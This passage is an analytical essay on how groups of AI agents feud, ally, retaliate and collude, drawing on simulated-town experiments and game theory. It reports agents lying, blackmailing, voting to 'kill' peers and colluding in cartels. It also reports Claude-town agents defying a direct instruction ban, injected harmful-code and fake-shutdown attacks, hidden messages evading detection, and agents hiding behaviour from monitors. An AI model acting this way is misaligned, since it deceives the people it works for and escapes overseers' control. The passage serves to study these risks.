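The company began a second experiment on 29 June 2026 and published the results in September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns, one for each of seven newer models and one mixed. A Bloomberg report by Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts only seven. The main change was that the researchers now attacked the towns themselves:

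1. From the fourth day, they sent messages that tried to trick agents into running harmful code.
2. On the tenth day, they circulated a false notice that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town.
3. On the thirteenth day, they provided a tool for searching other agents' private diaries, and said openly that it came from a security breach.

The false notice resembles a test of Simmel's and Coser's idea that a common enemy unites a group. Agents in the Gemini town adopted their first constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the notice appeared. Over the following days they adopted five more and voted unanimously to dissolve the town's bank. They also agreed on a time to escape together to a parallel world that did not exist. The threat seems to have produced agreement rather than fighting, as Simmel would expect. But the researchers sent the notice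 to every town still running, so there was no similar town without a threat to compare it with.

An imaginary enemy can evidently have the same effect as a real one for some time. No town checked the notice before reacting. The DeepSeek town found within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, yet over the next five days its agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of them. Unlike Dora and Cato, who might exaggerate a threat to keep Ben in the alliance, these agents kept repeating it without any such plan.

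Groups also punished their members on bad evidence. In one case, according to Barkley, agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a member. The vote let the group punish, but didn't give it the information that in-group policing needs. A mistaken punishment also does much more harm when it removes a player permanently than when it lasts two weeks.

Agents could use the diary tool to find material for blackmail, and the towns differed widely in how they used it. In the Gemini town, nine agents made 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. An agent in the Qwen town announced that it would not read anyone's notes, then searched them six times for secrets it could use against their owners. In the GPT-5.5 town, nobody read another agent's notes, and one agent offered two credits to anyone who could prove that a member had based a vote or decision on leaked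 material. Paying for evidence against an offender is less likely to start a feud than paying for an attack.

Agents in the Mistral town developed a saying about reputation, "the ledger remembers who", meaning that whatever an agent did would eventually count against it. Qubit reports that the phrase appeared 4,927 times, but this does not show that any agent behaved better because of it. A long memory can also prolong a grievance, as it does for players who use the grim strategy.

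The Grok town died on the fourth day again, this time with a newer model. Inc. Russia attributes this to lack of energy. All ten agents' energy fell to zero, and the simulation deleted them after 24 hours at that level. This makes it more likely that the first Grok town also failed mainly because its agents did not maintain their energy, with the fighting as a secondary cause.

Agents in the Claude town kept cooperating longest under outside pressure. They decided they needed to contact humans outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four people. Inc. Russia reports that they kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers cut off contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and sent one another about 81 per cent fewer messages. So a group of agents can pursue a joint aim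 for days without a contract or a reward for loyalty. These agents had no prize to divide, though, and none would have gained much by deserting.

The second experiment can't show whether newer models are more peaceful, because the company changed the models and added the attacks at the same time. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Qubit points out that the company recommends building safeguards into the system around an agent instead of relying on the agent's judgement, and that it sells services based on this approach. The data are public, so others can check the results.

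### From robbery to break-up

In an older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents robbed one another and retaliated until they submitted to a single agent. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's argument that people accept a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. A single ruler shares power with no one, so this outcome leaves no winning coalition to break up.

The table sets these cases against the sequence from Ada's short load to Dora's expulsion.

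| Step | Closest case among the agents | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | False claims of poverty in the Claude town | Any retaliation |
| Feud and open conflict | Punches, threats and thefts in the Grok town | A clear first defection |
| Collective retaliation | Votes to remove an agent | Allies who join a fight for a victim |
| Dominance | One agent locks out two others, or all submit to one | A coalition that wins together |
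| Break-up | Flora and Mira's separation | Control of the town and a dispute over the gains |

Agents in these experiments have defected, retaliated and fought openly, though not in one continuous sequence. They have also formed partnerships and punished others by vote. None of the experiments documents allies widening a feud into a war between coalitions, or members of a winning coalition then fighting each other over what they won.

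Researchers could test the missing alliance step with the company's data, without running a new simulation. Agents in the towns could label one another as friends, rivals or collaborators, and the logs record both these labels and the crimes. Researchers could check whether an agent was more likely to attack Flora after Flora had harmed one of its declared friends than after Flora had harmed a stranger. The Gemini town would be a good first case because its agents declared 43 of the 90 possible relationships and committed 683 crimes. If friendship made no difference there, the violence probably came from separate quarrels between individual agents.

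## Which features of AI agents change the dynamics?

Ada and Ben decide separately, can't read each other's minds and can't return after they die. Software agents can differ from them on all three points, and each difference changes the odds of a feud, joint retaliation or a break-up.

### Copies of the same model

In the laboratory, 13.6 per cent of winners chose to fight their allies over an equally split prize. At that rate, a coalition of five people choosing independently would fight after about half of its victories. Five copies of an AI agent that always made the same choice would fight after only 13.6 per cent of victories, but all five would attack at once. Among five independent people, that would happen about once in 21,000 victories. When any of them wanted to fight, it would usually be only one or two, and the others could restrain them.

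When agents are similar, alliances break up less often, but more members defect when they do. Similarity also weakens joint retaliation within a coalition, because the members who should punish a defector are probably defecting too.

Anthropic found that agents built on one model often act alike even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic describes this game in a single sentence, without the number of agents or rounds, so it only illustrates the problem. The company expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models.

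Shared mistakes also change which response rule works best. Suppose Ada and Ben are copies that play tit for tat and make mistakes in the same weeks, one week in a hundred. After a mistake, they keep copying each other's defection until another mistake returns them to cooperation. Over a long game, they cooperate half the time and defect half the time, averaging 2 a week, compared with 2.25 if their mistakes were independent. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both earn 1 in the week of a mistake and return to cooperation the next week, so they average 2.98.

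Tests on a single agent may not reveal how a large group of its copies will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups playing a naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters.

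Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between the two words in one pair, but groups favoured one of them. Groups of 3 settled on that word in 60 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Single Llama agents preferred one word in another pair, but groups of 6 or more tended to settle on the other. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

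Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a group outcome that departs from what its members prefer individually, not a conflict with human values. Their results come from a naming game, where everyone gains by agreeing, so they don't show how copies behave when they can profit from betrayal. If group size also matters in that situation, ten copies always sharing peacefully would be poor evidence of how a thousand would behave.

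In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents. If something in a shared environment makes one agent misbehave, it may affect all the others that encounter it. He recommends that the systems monitoring agents run on a different model from the agents themselves, ideally one from a different family.

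Similarity can also be a reason to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the argument that an agent facing a near-copy should expect the copy to make the same choice. If Ada thinks Ben will match her choice with probability s, she expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting. Cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The standard objection is that her choice doesn't cause his, so she still gains by defecting whatever he does.

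*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea from exact copies to similar opponents. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language-model agents typically defect in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but signals that they resemble their opponent can lead them to cooperate. Such cooperation would make feuds between copies less likely, but it might also divide agents into camps. If Ada and Ben run on one model and Cato on another, their similarity gives Ada and Ben a reason to spare each other but not Cato.

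Copies of an agent don't necessarily have the same goals. The agents on Anthropic's shared server were copies with incompatible orders, and they sabotaged one another before many of them agreed to a truce.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose Ada and Ben each send a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. They can then cooperate even if they will never meet again. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

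If both submit this program, each gets 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so they form what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. With these payoffs, the grim strategy needed a discount factor of at least 1/2, but here even a player who cares nothing about the future cooperates, because the punishment comes in the same round as the offence.

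Tennenholtz extended the method to any number of players. It can sustain any outcome the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold that player to. Everyone submits the same program, which compares each player's code with its own. If one player's code differs, the others all make the moves that hold that player's payoff down. The programs already include collective retaliation, so no bystander has to decide whether to join in.

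It offers less protection against a subgroup, because the theorem guarantees only that no player gains by leaving alone. If Ben and Cato both submit something else, Dora's program checks the players in order and punishes only the first of the two it reaches. Two allies who want to expel a third might therefore profit by leaving together.

Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents using it will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. CloneBot relied on a similar comparison in the 2020 Darwin Game, and one entrant found a way past it.

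One repair replaces the comparison with a proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists.

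The 2016 paper showed that computable programs can do this too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based programs also cooperate with one another. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove things about the output of large neural networks, which include language models.

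Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead. With a small probability ε, Ada's program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates Ben's program playing against hers and copies what his does. If his works the same way, the two may simulate each other in a chain that ends when one cooperates without running a simulation. With ε at 5 per cent, the chain has 20 steps on average.

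Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, except that it responds to a simulated move instead of last week's move. With the usual payoffs, Ben has no reason to defect even occasionally as long as ε is at most 1/3, which was also the limit on forgiveness for generous tit for tat.

Working out whom to punish is harder with three players. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Ben and Cato can each either give everyone 3, themselves included, or keep 8. Ada produces nothing, but she can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If both men cooperate and she leaves them alone, all three get 6. If Ben keeps his 8 while Cato cooperates, Ben gets 11. Ada can reduce this to 8, but that is still more than 6. Ben falls to 5 only if Cato also keeps his 8. Ada and Cato must therefore both act to deter Ben, but when Ada's simulation shows Cato keeping his 8, she can't tell whether he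 is cheating or punishing Ben.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they simulate the same history of play and can see who defected first. This restores almost all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, some of which simulation can't achieve without shared random numbers. Feuding sides that each think they are responding to the other lack such a common history.

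Language models can write programs for these games, but making the code open doesn't prevent deception. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found both deceptive and cooperative strategies in the programs that models wrote. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of what every pair from a library of eight small programs will do. Nobody can yet prove what a language model will do in this way, so an agent's promise may be more credible if a small program carries it out.

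### Binding promises and threats

If a program divided the prize after a victory, Cato would not have to trust Ben to share it. But a credible promise not to turn on allies solves only part of the alliance formation puzzle, because allies can still free-ride. In the lottery contest, even allies who are sure to share the prize do no better than they would alone, unless the program also fixes how much each contributes. The learning agents in the Gifting game signed contracts that covered contributions, and they formed alliances.

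Binding promises make a winning alliance less likely to break up, but they can make the first war more likely. In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, mistrust among the potential winners can prevent war, and a binding promise would remove that mistrust.

Much depends on whether agents can make binding promises to their enemies as well as to their allies, because such promises can prevent a war. In the earlier example of a shifting balance of power, Ben's side attacked because nobody could hold Ada to her promise of 30 next year. If she could bind herself to that promise, Ben's side would get 130 without fighting, compared with 128 from war.

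An agent can also bind itself to retaliate. Hammond and colleagues call commitment "dual-use" for this reason. They also warn of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself first. If Ada and Ben are dividing 100 and each irrevocably commits to fight if offered less than 60, they will fight, although both would have preferred an even split.

Automatic retaliation can turn a mistake into a war. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Suppose one side installs a similar system that cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but has a 5 per cent chance each year of responding to a false alarm. The yearly chance of war falls to about 6 per cent. If the other side installs the same system without deterring any more attacks, the chance rises to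 almost 11 per cent, higher than with no automatic threats. If the allies on both sides have bound themselves to join in, a single false alarm brings them all into the war.

### Players that can come back

If an agent's owner keeps a copy, a rival can't permanently eliminate the agent by destroying it, which weakens the case for striking first. In the two-period example based on Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side expected 90 from fighting and 77.5 from settling, because the winner of a fight would have no rival in the second period. If the loser instead returns on equal terms with probability r, and another war would again destroy a tenth of the resource, each side expects 90 − 20.25r from fighting. Fighting is then better than settling only if r is below about 62 per cent.

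Restoration also makes threats of later punishment more credible, because the victim will be there to carry them out. For the same reason, Ben and Cato have less to gain from expelling Dora. But an attacker that can come back risks less by starting a fight.

Restoring an agent from a backup does not restore its boats in the game or, in practice, its money, accounts and access to machines. A winner that has taken these may not care whether the loser returns. If it does care, it has a reason to destroy the backups too, which would extend the fight to other systems belonging to the loser's owner.

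If a defeated agent's owner restores it from a saved copy, it won't remember anything that happened after the copy was saved. It may have forgotten the grievance that kept a feud going, but also the promises it made. These are predictions, since none of the experiments in earlier sections included a defeated agent returning from a copy.

### Retaliation at machine speed

Agents that move once a second play 200 rounds in just over three minutes, whereas traders who meet weekly take almost four years. If the players use tit for tat and make an error in one of every hundred moves, their expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.27 over those rounds. With agents, nearly all of the decline happens before anyone has read the log.

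Agents that act faster can also make peace faster. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, the fighting stopped in the sixth period, which would be six seconds after it began if each period lasted one second. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the agents' rules don't allow forgiveness, or when a single act does permanent harm.

It can also make similar agents overwhelm a shared system. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents checked for openings up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

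Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing agents to pause when their behaviour crosses set limits. They cite the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading was temporarily halted. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Cooling-off periods reduced aggression in the vendetta experiment, perhaps because anger faded. Waiting may not calm agents, but a pause gives people time to step in.

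### Knowing whom to punish

Agents can punish a cheater only if they recognize it later, and an agent may be able to return under a new name. Suppose Ada cheats, gains 2 and comes back the next week as a stranger. If the other traders trust strangers fully, she loses nothing. If they refuse to cooperate with newcomers for a while, she earns 1 a week instead of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, she loses 1.8 if they refuse for one week, which is less than she gained by cheating. If they refuse for two weeks, she loses 3.42, which is enough to deter her, but every honest newcomer has to go through the same two weeks.

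Hammond and colleagues recommend giving each agent a unique identifier so it can build a reputation. This would make punishment more precise and reduce the need to retaliate against a whole group. But an identifier isn't enough to assign blame when many agents share a model. If one copy cheats, others with similar instructions probably would too, so Ben has more reason to suspect them than to suspect a human cheat's neighbours. Copies may therefore attract more collective retaliation than people do. They may also be worse at in-group policing, because they are likely to share the offender's faults.

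Agents also have to use the record. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed close to 85 per cent as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

### Safeguards and the problem of collusion

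The tools that help agents avoid conflict can also help them cooperate against someone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. Suppose Ada and Ben sell goods that cost them 10 each, charge 20 and split 100 customers, so each earns 500. If Ada cuts her price to 19 and wins every customer, she earns 900. If Ben has promised to match her price, she keeps only her 50 customers and earns 450. Ada then has no reason to cut her price, so a promise that seems to help customers keeps the price high.

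There is real-world evidence for this worry. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

Forgiving response rules could end a price war as easily as a feud, which would help sellers collude. But they probably add little to that danger, since Anthropic's sellers matched one another's prices even without a direct channel of communication. The concern about harmful cooperation is stronger for mediators. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model agents propose mediators and choose one by approval voting, knowing in advance what it would do in every situation. For example, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of two players if both use it, and defect on behalf of one who uses it alone. This could prevent a feud, but a majority could also approve a mediator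 that favours its own members, which would help a dominant coalition enforce its will.

The objection applies most strongly to binding commitments, because they can hold a cartel together or make an extortion threat credible. Hammond and colleagues would restrict where agents can use them, and see identifiers and shared rules as ways to build trust that are harder to misuse. Without binding commitments, an agent can still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it has to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards.

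Identifiers also help outsiders trace a cartel, unless its members can hide their messages. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages undetected 26 per cent of the time. Monitoring everything more closely would intrude on the privacy of the people the agents work for.

Anderson sees the same tension in how companies train agents. Training them to work together may make them defer to a group that has started colluding, while training them to compete may encourage conflict and make them harder to correct. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out that training and some business-specific training. Anderson argues that adding another language model to penalize bad behaviour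 may not help, because agents may learn to hide it.

Appealing to a human is less useful to a cartel, because a cartel doesn't want outsiders to investigate it. An appeal also lets a person call off retaliation after a false alarm. But a threat is less credible if a person can cancel it, so owners who rely on threats have a reason to give up the power to cancel them.

People with the power to intervene may not use it. During the Iraq war in 2003, the operators of an automated US missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. An appeal can work only if the agents stop acting long enough for someone to find out what happened.
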